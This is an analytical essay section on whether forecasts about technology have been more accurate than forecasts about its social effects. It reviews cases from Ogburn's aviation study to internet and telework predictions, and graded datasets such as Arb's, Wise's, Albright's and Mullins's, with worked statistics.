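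Ogburn's largest attempt at forecasting was *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946), which considered the effects of aircraft in 21 areas of life, including religion, crime and marketing. Americans then loved flying, and the historian Joseph Corn found that enthusiasts called themselves disciples, apostles and prophets of a "winged gospel". In 1927, according to Inverse's *Why Aren't We Flying Our Personal Airplanes to Hugo Gernsback's Country House*, the magazine publisher Hugo Gernsback predicted that by 1947 aeroplanes would let people move away from cities. People did move away, but they used cars. In the 1930s Eugene Vidal, who ran the federal Bureau of Air Commerce, promoted a $700 aeroplane that would cost no more than a good car. Seton Hill University's *The Coming Air Age [of 1952]* (2002) reproduces the helicopter designer Igor Sikorsky's vision of a box with a button that sends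 a radio signal to summon a flying machine.

Ogburn began with population, predicting that aviation would probably reduce births "slightly". Some families had put off having a child to afford a car, and he thought others would do the same to afford an aircraft. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted by Caslon Analytics, found this hard to believe. American births rose from 3.4 million in 1946 to 4.3 million in 1957. The family aeroplane never became common, and manufacturers' sales of light aircraft fell from about 35,000 in 1946 to fewer than 4,000 in 1949.

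In 1991 Richter judged Ogburn's predictions flawed in many respects. Dominick Pisano, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, judges them much more favourably. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Social and Cultural History of Aviation and Spaceflight*, he credits Ogburn with several insightful predictions and, above all, with restraint at a time of "intense and misguided optimism". He says Ogburn paid attention to what ordinary people thought and felt, while promoters talked about what they believed possible.

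Both verdicts can be right, because Richter compares Ogburn's forecasts with what happened after 1946, while Pisano compares them with what other people were predicting in 1946. A forecaster who expects a slight fall in births is wrong, but less wrong than one who expects a helicopter at every bus stop. Ogburn could be wrong often and still do better than other forecasters of his day. It's hard to tell how much better, though, because Pisano doesn't list the insightful predictions.

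The forecast about births also shows where Ogburn went wrong. Suppose one family in ten had bought an aircraft and had 5% fewer children as a result. American births would have fallen by 0.5%, or about 17,000 a year. If only one family in a thousand had bought one, the fall would have been 170. His claim about what families do when they buy something expensive may well have been correct, but the effect on births also depended on how many families bought aircraft, and he was too optimistic about that.

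A year later Ogburn handled adoption much better. Litwin Books' *An illustration of the difficulty of being a good futurist* reproduces a passage from 1947 about a machine that would receive a newspaper by radio and print it at home. Ogburn noted that the ordinary newspaper was a cheap substitute. He thought farmers might want the machine because their papers came late, but only those with electricity could use it, many would rather buy something else, and they could already hear the news on the radio for less. He concluded that nobody knew how much the machine would be used. Newspapers and radio stations experimented with the service in the 1930s and 1940s and then dropped it. The usual scoring rules give Ogburn no credit because he made no prediction, but the passage would have given an investor good reason to stay out.

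### The internet from 1990 to 1995

As a successor to Pool's study of the telephone, Elon University and the Pew Internet Project built a database of thousands of predictions about the internet published between 1990 and 1995, when it was spreading from universities to the public. In *Why Predictions Matter*, Janna Quitney Anderson explains the project's purpose, arguing that what enthusiasts and sceptics say at the start of a new technology can help people make better policy. She also cites Pool's own forecast, made before his death in 1984, that linked computers would produce a free-wheeling system of communication that regulators would challenge.

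Some of the boldest political forecasts were among the worst. Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the MIT Media Lab, wrote in *Being Digital* (1995) that nation states would evaporate like mothballs. Governments have since built national firewalls, fined internet companies and made them store data within national borders. The publisher Jay Kinney was more careful in *Wired* the same year. According to his entry in the Elon University database, he expected the Net to be as useful to Shell Oil as to someone publishing a dissident magazine from a bedroom, and thought the integration of the world economy might matter more than the variety of opinion online. He was right about who would use the Net, but he too thought national borders were becoming anachronistic.

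In 1991 David Ronfeldt, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, wrote a think-piece about how information technology affects politics and government. He coined the word "cyberocracy" for rule by way of information, and suggested that it might produce more advanced forms of both democracy and totalitarianism. Re-reading the piece years later, he thought many of its points still held. They do, but his forecast would have been hard to get wrong because it allowed for both outcomes.

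Some people expected the internet to revive community by giving those with shared interests a place to meet, and others expected it to draw people away from their friends. Anderson and Stoneman checked both forecasts against diaries of how people spent their time. In four developed countries, the average time given to paid work, socialising, reading and television barely changed from the 1970s to the early 2000s, although the internet and mobile phones spread rapidly towards the end of that period. They also used a survey that followed the same people before and after they went online. In the first year, time on the web had no significant relation to time spent socialising. Over two years, each extra hour online went with six minutes less socialising, and browsing mostly replaced television and doing nothing.

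According to his Elon University entry, Tom Forester argued in 1992 that computers would not transform life at home, because consumers had shown little interest in a series of automated "homes of the future". For about fifteen years he looked right. But Americans spent about three quarters of an hour a day socialising in 2003 and little more than half an hour in 2023. Researchers disagree about how much of this fall to blame on phones, but Forester's evidence came from expensive houses and gave him no information about the effects of cheap computers that almost everyone carries.

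One of the best forecasts concerned privacy. In *The Virtual Community* (1993) the writer Howard Rheingold, another contributor to the database, warned that the most insidious attack on privacy might come from the marketplace rather than a dictatorship. Companies were already trading records of what people bought, and computer networks would make such records cheaper to collect. In 1991 the software company Lotus had cancelled a product containing data on 120 million Americans after some 30,000 people complained, and someone extrapolating from that episode would instead have expected the public to stop commercial tracking.

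The predictions probably had omissions too. Anderson and Stoneman ask who would have predicted that people would use text messages to end relationships, organise protests or look busy. An engineer sent the first text message in December 1992, in the middle of the period the database covers.

Philip Agre (2002) called the internet a perfect screen on which a society can project its hopes and fears. He proposed that it mostly amplifies forces already at work. Rheingold's forecast fits this idea well, since marketers already wanted the data, and so does Kinney's remark about Shell. A forecaster using this idea would start with what people are already trying to do and ask who will now be able to do more of it. The idea helps less when existing forces pull in opposite directions, as in 1995, when both the censor and the dissident had good reasons to want the internet.

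### Telework and the habit of holding society still

In *Failed technology futures* (2000), Frank Geels and Wim Smit reviewed past expectations of how information and communication technology would affect traffic and transport, and identified seven recurring pitfalls. According to van der Duin and colleagues, Geels and Smit concluded that forecasters often overlook or misjudge the changes in society that a new technology requires. Forecasters imagine one technology changing and, without really deciding to, assume that everything else will stay the same.

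Carl Benz supposedly predicted in 1901 that the world market for cars would never exceed about 1.5 million, because no more than a million people could ever train as chauffeurs. The forecast assumed that cars, like carriages, would need hired drivers. Caslon Analytics, which lists that remark, also lists a 1981 forecast by the US General Accounting Office that email would put two thirds of postal workers out of work by 2000. In 1999 the US Postal Service had more career employees than ever before, partly because economic growth had increased the number of bills and advertisements in the mail.

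Working from home is the longest-running case, and it is directly relevant to the traffic forecasts that Geels and Smit studied. In 1964 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke coined the slogan "Don't commute—communicate!" and predicted that the city would disintegrate by 2000. In 1971 AT&T expected all Americans to be working from home by 1990. In the 1970s the engineer Jack Nilles, stuck in Los Angeles traffic, more modestly proposed suburban offices linked by telecommunications, which staff could reach by a short drive, on foot or by bicycle. In *The Third Wave* (1980) the futurist Alvin Toffler imagined families working together in an "electronic cottage". He wrote that cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition if as little as 10 to 20% of the workforce switched to working at home over the next 20 to 30 years.

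The technical part of the forecast was right, since most homes did get a computer and a fast connection, but the rest was not. According to figures from the researcher Patricia Mokhtarian, cited in The New Republic, 2.3% of workers were based at home in 1980 and 5.3% in 2018. IBM had about 40% of its staff working off-site in 2009 but called many of them back in the following decade, and Yahoo banned remote work in 2013.

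Forecasters had assumed that at least two things would stay constant. One was the amount of communication and travel. In the early 1980s, IBM's engineers sized the computer for the company's new e-mail system by counting paper memos. Staff overwhelmed the $10 million machine within a week because they wrote far more messages than before. Similarly, *ICT Innovation and Sustainability of the Transport Sector* describes how information and communication technology can replace some journeys while generating new ones. The 1908 article that predicted battery trucks would cut congestion to an eighth also assumed that the amount of goods being moved would stay constant.

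The other was the office, where managers like to see their staff, who also like to be seen. In the late 1990s the academic Ralph Westfall listed reasons why telework had disappointed. He called one of them "illegitimacy", meaning that colleagues suspected people at home of not really working unless they had an acceptable excuse such as their health.

Better forecasts of telework were available at the time. By 1972, researchers at University College London had finished a four-year study of remote meetings. They found that sound alone was good enough for routine decisions, but that bargaining and getting to know people needed pictures, and even then worked less well than in person. They warned that losing some kinds of contact might slow adoption, and foresaw that cheap messages would multiply. In 1994, according to an Elon University entry, Wired wrote that telecommuting would not catch on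 because most employees believed they had to be visible to win promotion. That forecast held for a quarter of a century, for the reason Wired gave.

By April 2020, 62% of American workers had switched to working from home because of the pandemic, and since the reason was health, it no longer looked like shirking. The share who mainly work at home has since settled at about 14%, by the census measure for 2023. It therefore reached Toffler's 10 to 20% more than a decade after his latest date, and for a reason he never mentioned. City centres have lost office workers, but it would be an exaggeration to call families or politics unrecognisable as a result.

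Carelessness may not be the whole explanation. *Failed technology futures* also argues that forecasts naturally begin as sweeping promises and become more realistic later, because expectations help shape a technology's development. An inventor who promises to abolish commuting will attract more money than one who promises to help 5% of workers. Teaching such inventors a better forecasting method would do little good, since their exaggerated forecasts already bring in the money they need.

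For forecasters who do want to be right, Elzen, Geels and colleagues (2002), in *Socio-Technical Scenarios as a tool for Transition Policy*, proposed a remedy. They complained that conventional methods assume consumers with fixed preferences and study each technology alone. Their method is to write a history of the future in which three levels interact. The first is the broad landscape of culture, climate policy and so on, and the next is the established way of doing things in a sector such as road transport, with its rules, habits and infrastructure. New technologies grow in small niches beneath it. Every step in the story must follow a pattern known from past changes, such as two technologies merging, as the electric and the petrol car did in the hybrid. (Today forecasters can also run behavioural experiments on technologies that do not exist yet.)

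They offered plausible stories rather than predictions, but the stories can still be compared with what happened. In the scenario they called "High Tech Individual Mobility", governments gradually brought in road pricing between 2005 and 2010. London and Stockholm did charge drivers to enter the centre. But the Dutch government dropped its plan for a national charge per kilometre in 2010, so even a method built around institutions could not predict what that government would do.

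Van der Duin and colleagues add that forecasters can overlook the possibility that the problem a technology is meant to solve may disappear before the technology is ready, an error they call "future technology myopia". Their example is the flying car. They argue that by the time it is widely available, simpler inventions such as connected self-driving cars will most probably have solved congestion on the ground. But this is also a forecast, and it could be wrong. If self-driving cars free up road space and make journeys more pleasant, people may travel more and fill the roads again.

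### Whether anyone could have known beforehand

The main objection to this view is that a sound method is easy to recognise once we know the result. Late in 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) says this made him famous for the worst decision in American business history. Yet Orton had the qualifications that Pool admired. He ran the country's largest telegraph company and knew that its customers paid for messages between distant cities. Bell's telephone could then carry speech reliably over only a few miles. A year or so later Western Union had its own telephone business, which suggests that Orton's company could change its decision when the facts changed.

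According to *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg said that the future was "obviously not obvious" to people who witnessed most of the major inventions of the twentieth century. IBM had an unusually good chance to predict demand for one of its new computers. By the company's account, quoted by Caslon Analytics, staff who knew the machine and its rent took the paper plan in person to some 20 organisations that they thought could use such a computer. They expected five orders and got 18.

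A defender can reply that careful forecasters need only do better than careless ones. But asking about price, substitutes and habits mostly turns up reasons why people will not change. It led Ogburn to doubt the radio newspaper, and Wired to doubt telecommuting. Most inventions do fail to change society, so people who reason like this will often be right, but so will anyone who forecasts "no change" every time. In 1995 the astrophysicist Clifford Stoll, who criticised internet hype in his book *Silicon Snake Oil*, dismissed online shopping in Newsweek because his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. His evidence was accurate, relevant and about the market. Asking these questions helps forecasters see through hype, but it can also lead them to dismiss the few technologies that matter most.

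It can even be unclear whether a forecast failed. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), defends reviewing old forecasts as a way to learn from mistakes. Its examples of inaccurate predictions for 2000 include passenger travel by ballistic missile, a society in which only 10% of people work, and easily available mood-regulating drugs. The last was not clearly wrong, since by 2000 doctors were prescribing antidepressants to millions of people.

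To show that method makes the difference, someone would have to first write down the rules, then use them to sort old forecasts into well made and badly made without knowing how they turned out, and then count the successes in each group. Pool, Crabtree, and Geels and Smit all knew the outcomes before they looked for reasons.

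## The view that the gap comes from which forecasts are made and how they are judged

Sceptics doubt that social forecasts fail more often than technical ones, a claim accepted both by people who think society is inherently hard to predict and by people who blame careless forecasters. The sceptics think forecasts succeed when they extend a long record of measurements, such as chip prices or population size. Technical forecasts may look better only because more of them have such a record, or because judges are more lenient with them.

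### Forecasts that follow a trend

The best evidence that measured trends are predictable comes from the cost of technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well someone could have forecast costs by simply extending past changes. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is its average yearly change, and n is that year's random shock, whose standard deviation is K. The forecaster calculates the average change over the last m years and assumes it will continue.

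Such a forecast goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks add up, which contributes K²t to the variance of the error after t years. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m noisy years, and a mistake in the slope of a line matters more the further the line runs, which contributes K²t²/m. Together these give

error variance ≈ K² × (t + t²/m)

Suppose a component costs $100 and gets about 10% cheaper each year, with K = 0.1, so that in a typical year its cost strays about 10% from the trend. With ten years of data, the forecast for ten years ahead is $37. The error variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2, so the standard error is about 0.45 in the logarithm of cost, or a factor of about 1.6 either way. About two times in three, the true cost should be between $24 and $58.

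To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. From each past year, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. After they allowed for this, the formula fitted well. In the example, the correction raises the standard error to about 0.59, or a factor of 1.8.

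A forecaster who has a trend to extrapolate therefore knows roughly how wrong the forecast is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond could estimate, for example, that solar modules had about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013.

Some cost trends are much steadier than others. Given the noise Farmer and Lafond measured in each trend, a ten-year forecast from ten years of data would typically be within about 9% of the true cost for American milk, but only within a factor of about 40 for DNA sequencing. The technologies that improved fastest also had the noisiest trends, so forecasts of their costs were the least reliable.

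The test also makes the method look a little better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether its cost had fallen, which a forecaster in the early years could not have done. The 13 technologies they left out included nuclear electricity. They note that expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

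Many technical forecasts have no trend to follow. In 1960 Arthur C. Clarke imagined factories that would use cheap power from fusion reactors to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Nobody had ever sold fusion power, so he had no past costs to extrapolate from and was no better placed than someone forecasting how the car would change courtship.

### Forecasts too vague to check

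Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that had graded large sets of old long-range forecasts, considered grading some himself, and commissioned a new study, but these efforts yielded little. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) lists seven reasons for the poor result, beginning with the vagueness of the forecasts.

He gives examples of clear and vague forecasts. In 1980 someone forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Anyone can check that against the true figure, which was about 6.1 billion. In 1964 someone else forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. That can't be checked because the forecaster didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast has to be.

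The forecast about people, on population growth, can be checked, but the one about a technique can't. The population forecast isn't strictly a social forecast, because the forecaster didn't tie the growth to a particular technology, but it shows that claims about people can be as precise as claims about machines. Even precise claims can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources the graders found disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

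Vagueness can create a gap where none exists. Suppose that half of all forecasts come true, whether they are technical or social, but that 10% of the technical ones and 50% of the social ones are too vague to check. The result then depends on what the judge does with the vague ones:

| Vague forecasts | Technical hit rate | Social hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50% | 50% |
| Counted as wrong | 45% | 25% |
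| Counted as right | 55% | 75% |

Muehlhauser's other reasons apply even to clear forecasts. Old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration, and few of their forecasts come with a baseline. They also had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies ever went back to check them.

He adds that few studies were designed to show why some forecasts did better than others. He also questions how closely the old exercises resemble his own organisation's forecasts, since its staff have had calibration training and can learn from earlier research.

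### Strict and lenient graders

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of advanced AI. In 2022 he commissioned the research firm Arb to grade predictions by Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He reasoned that because they were famous for their stories, nobody could accuse him of picking people known for being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous. It also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture.

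In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky counted predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and left ambiguous ones out of his percentages. Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive because many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious, but he thought Heinlein's was really bad. Overall, he called the three mediocre but not hopeless.

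He did not compare technical predictions with the rest, but his figures allow it. Subtracting the technology predictions from the totals gives these hit rates:

| Writer | What technology could do | Its interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |
| All three | 51% (110 of 216) | 35% (61 of 173) |

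All three writers did better on technology. If the ambiguous predictions count as misses, the totals fall to 42% and 31%, and the gap shrinks from about 16 percentage points to 12.

The forecasts in the two columns are not equally hard, though. In 1950 Clarke, who had a degree in physics and mathematics, wrote that rocket motors might eventually reach exhaust speeds of 4 to 4.5 kilometres a second, which he could work out from the physics. Arb marked it right. In 1986 he described societies in 2019 whose members would seek out near-death experiences, and Arb marked that wrong. On Arb's scale of difficulty, where 1 means already generally known and 5 means prescient, the rocket forecast scored 2 and the one about societies scored 4. Some of the gap may come from Clarke taking more care with his forecasts about rockets than with his playful ones about culture.

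The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different set of futurists, taken from a list on Wikipedia, and gave them much lower marks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7%, the business writer Patrick Dixon 10% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86% for him on the same list of predictions.

Part of the difference arises because Luu and Karnofsky mostly judged different people, but they also followed different rules. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, while Karnofsky drops it along with the ambiguous cases. Luu refuses to grade a statement that something "may well" happen, since no outcome could refute it, but found that Arb had marked one such statement right. Luu also declines to grade forecasts that an existing trend will become somewhat more important, some of which Arb marked right. Arb gave full marks to Clarke's remark that people should start worrying about the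 values of AI, while noting that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". Luu accepts that the three novelists would still beat the futurists under stricter rules, but accuses Karnofsky of rounding up towards the conclusion he wanted.

Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both Karnofsky and Luu assessed. Volunteers had rated 105 of his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reported that 52% were flatly false, but judged Kurzweil's overall record to be between mediocre and fine. Luu averaged the votes on each prediction and found only three whose average rounded to "true". *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply to Luu, shows that the count depends on how the votes are combined. The same votes give six true predictions if the median vote has to be "true", eight if the average only has to be better than "weakly true", and 14 if the most common vote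 has to be "true". For the prediction that cochlear implants would be very effective and widely used, the most common vote was "true", but many raters chose one of the two "false" grades, perhaps because they interpreted "widely used" differently.

Even the list of forecasts depends on who draws it up. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to find and grade the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, following Arb's marking scheme. Arb had found 14 predictions and the model found 15. Ten of these matched, and seven of the ten received the same mark, though the model was generally harsher. The model missed Asimov's forecast that birth rates would move towards replacement level. Spicer thought this was probably because it had classified the forecast as unrelated to technology. World birth rates did fall a long way, so the omission removed a successful forecast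 about people from Asimov's record.

### Forecasts that are technical and social at once

Arb's files also show that it can be hard to sort forecasts as technical or social. Clarke forecast in 1986 that computers would eliminate some clerical jobs, and Arb filed this under technology and marked it right. By the five questions it is a social forecast, because it is about what employers will do. Moving this one success to the social group would make almost no difference to the totals, but the same doubt applies to many other forecasts.

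Digging with nuclear explosives is a harder case. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed this among the technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) ranks the book among the best-known works of professional futurism. A later paper judged about 45% of the book's forecasts accurate.

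They had good grounds. Under Project Plowshare, the American programme for peaceful nuclear explosions, a 1962 test in Nevada had moved 12 million tons of earth. According to the Environment & Society Portal, a study in the late 1950s had suggested using more than 200 nuclear explosives to cut a new canal through Panama. By 1970 the scientists involved had conceded that the canal would not be built.

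Politics had interfered from the start. Physics Today's *Peaceful nuclear explosives* recounts that the government announced Plowshare in June 1958, and that four months later a moratorium stopped nuclear tests for about three years. The test ban treaty of 1963 then prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border. In December 1968 a test released radioactivity beyond the site, and officials approved no more crater tests. KQED's *The Nuclear Canal* concludes that public anxiety and the treaties made it almost impossible to collect the data the project needed. Historians have mostly blamed public relations for the canal's failure, though the Environment & Society Portal's article also points to physical limits.

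So it is unclear whether the technical forecast was wrong. The explosives dug holes, but nobody found out whether they could dig a canal cleanly and cheaply enough, partly because governments stopped the experiments that would have shown this. What counts as clean enough also depends on how much fallout people will accept.

Sociologists and historians of technology have argued that people normally disagree about whether a technology works, depending on who they are and what they want it for. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave the example of the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, which young sportsmen thought worked very well and many women and older men thought was dangerous. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem, and they laughed at it until bicycles fitted with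 it started winning races.

The historian Thomas Hughes found the same mixture in electric lighting. Thomas Edison wanted a lamp filament with high electrical resistance because it would let him use less copper wire, which he had to do to compete with gas on price. A forecast of Edison's filament would therefore have been partly a forecast about the gas market. If technical and social causes are this mixed, Pinch, Bijker and Hughes would have good reason to object to scoring the two kinds of forecast separately.

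A forecaster can reply that scoring forecasts only requires their outcomes to be separate, even if the causes are not. Anyone can check whether a device existed by a given date, what it cost and how many people used it, without deciding why. Nuclear excavation was possible, but hardly anyone adopted it. Treaties restricted it and public opinion turned against it. A judge can mark definite answers to the five questions, except that the second has no clear answer here because nobody established how good and cheap nuclear excavation could get.

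Costs fall partly because people buy more and manufacturers gain experience, so in principle a cost forecast requires a sales forecast. In practice, cost records suggest that leaving sales out often does little harm. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts that extend past cost trends over time with forecasts based on the total number of units produced. The two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Sales of a growing technology tend to rise fairly steadily, so a forecaster who ignores them loses little accuracy until that growth changes.

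But splitting forecasts into technical and social parts can introduce its own bias. Kahn and Wiener forecast that people would use nuclear explosives for digging, and hardly anyone did. A judge who splits this forecast records a technical hit, because the explosives could dig, and a social miss. If the judge does the same for every working machine that people rejected, technical forecasts will automatically score better, since a machine has to work before anyone can reject it.

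The remedy is to score each question only when the forecaster got the earlier ones right. The imaginary forecaster whose complete forecasts about institutions were right only 33% of the time would then score 80% on institutions, the same as on whether the machine can be built.

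## Old forecasts scored side by side, 1890 to 2018

Arb found that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were right more often about technology than about its effects, but these were only three novelists. Other researchers have graded much larger sets of forecasts by scientists, government agencies and expert panels. If the gap is general, it should also appear in these sets when the same judges apply the same rule to both kinds of forecast.

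### American forecasts from 1890 to 1940

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) provides the most direct comparison. Wise compared predictions that Americans made in those years about technological changes and their effects with what had happened. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980), a review of research on expert forecasters, gives the number of predictions as 1,556. Wise found that fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Predictions of effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical change.

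"Significantly" is a statistical term here, and normally means that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than one time in 20. In a big sample, even a small gap can be significant. If Wise had 778 predictions of each kind, a difference of about five percentage points would have been enough. His result is good evidence that a gap existed, but gives little indication of how wide it was.

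Wise gave credit to predictions that were still coming true. This probably helped predictions of effects, because a judge can describe almost any slow social change as under way, while it is usually clearer whether a machine exists. Even so, predictions of effects did worse than technical ones.

Some of the predicted effects may have failed only because their technology never arrived, so the result doesn't show that effects are harder to foresee once a technology has arrived.

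Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same. This is some evidence against the suggestion that forecasters could do well on social questions by always predicting "no change". But people seldom publish a prediction of no change unless somebody else has predicted change, so Wise's examples were probably about matters in dispute.

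Experts had little or no advantage. Wise concluded that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise, and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Armstrong, however, reports that in the same study people with experience in the relevant field seemed to do slightly better than outsiders. He found a similarly small advantage in a 1950 study in which 26 experts in the social and natural sciences forecast 123 events. Ithiel de Sola Pool had written that the telephone's best forecasters combined technical knowledge with market analysis. If Wise is right, the technical knowledge alone would not have helped them much.

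### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

Wise's forecasters ranged from experts to people with no special knowledge. Kahn and Wiener were professionals, and they listed 100 innovations in *The Year 2000*. In Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds rated each item independently. According to Muehlhauser, their scale had five points: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better, and about 45 of the 100 passed.

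Albright sorted the list into nine fields, including defence, materials, health, aerospace and lifestyle, according to Bell Labs' summary of the study. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, and no other field exceeded about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to the record of rising performance and falling cost that computers and communication already had in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

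The sceptics' view fits this result well, because every item was on a list of technical innovations and yet accuracy varied greatly between fields. The label "technical" is also loose, since one of the four best-rated forecasts, the "pervasive business use of computers", is partly a social claim about what firms will do. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, and the other two were about cheap defence against ballistic missiles and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and other peaceful jobs. Kahn and Wiener did better at predicting that businesses would buy a machine that kept getting cheaper than at predicting a medical technique that nobody had begun to make work.

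They were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive by 2000. His evidence is a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range goes up to odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list more likely than that.

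If they had given each of the 100 items a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% for every item would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser allows that Kahn and Wiener may have meant something weaker, perhaps a likelihood between 65% and 90%. At 75% they would have scored 0.34, still worse than saying 50% every time.

More recent forecasters may have done better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, checked 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high. They too found large differences between fields, here between technologies that gather and process information and those that work by physical force. They did not score forecasts of how the new equipment would change war or armies, so their study can't show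 whether those were less accurate.

### Technology, population and the economy in one sample

The study that Muehlhauser commissioned for Open Philanthropy covered more than technology. It followed earlier work for the US Department of Defense, in which the same contractor graded 300 technology forecasts. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), which drew on that earlier work, reported that only two of nine attributes significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Forecasts about computers and robots also did better than others, though the data did not explain why. Experts had the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods predicted dates best.

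For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), Open Philanthropy chose 17 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins's team dropped one because it only cited other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and the team managed to check 435 of them, using at least two sources where possible.

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If a forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside the range.

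| Subject | Successes | Forecasts checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| Demographics | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |
| **Everything except technology** | **100** | **307** | **33%** |

Technology leads the other subjects combined by about four percentage points. To see whether chance could explain this, we can compare the lead with its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance alone typically produces:

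standard error = √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the hit rate for all the forecasts combined, 0.34, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of technology forecasts (128) and other forecasts (307). The standard error is about five points, which is larger than the lead. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a lead at least this big, in either direction, about four times in ten.

The figures don't prove that forecasts about technology and forecasts about other subjects are equally accurate. They are compatible with anything from a lead of about 6 points for the other subjects to one of about 14 points for technology. Reliably detecting a real gap of four points would require grading about 2,000 forecasts of each kind.

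The successes in the table above add up to 147, but those in each of Mullins's tables by document, method and horizon add up to 152. If all five missing successes were technology forecasts, the lead would grow to eight points and still not be significant.

Economic forecasts did worse than technical ones by 18 points. That is nearly three standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about four times in 1,000. Mullins suggests that method may be part of the reason, since 53% of the economic forecasts came from gaming and scenarios, which did worse than most other methods. But if the economic forecasts had succeeded as often as the average forecast made by the same methods, their hit rate would have been about 35%, so method seems to explain very little.

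A better reason for caution is that the 91 economic forecasts were not independent. They came from only eight documents, and a model that overestimates world economic growth will probably be wrong about many regions at once. The forecasts therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

Population forecasts had the highest hit rate, and including them masks much of the difference between technology and the other subjects. Without them, the other subjects' hit rate falls to 44 of 172, or 26%, and technology's lead rises to 11 points. That lead is just large enough to be significant, but it would not be if the five missing successes belonged to the other subjects.

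Population could reasonably be left out, since these forecasts weren't tied to a technology. Some were also easy, such as the forecast that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000. The 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was too high, but the world reached that number within about three years, inside the six-year margin for a 20-year forecast. The 30% rule is lenient on forecasts of anything that grows slowly and steadily.

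However, the same argument applies to the other subjects, since a forecast of economic growth or oil supply isn't usually a claim about what a technology will do to society either. Mullins had no category for habits, institutions or beliefs, so the study compares topics and does not directly test whether social consequences are harder to foresee.

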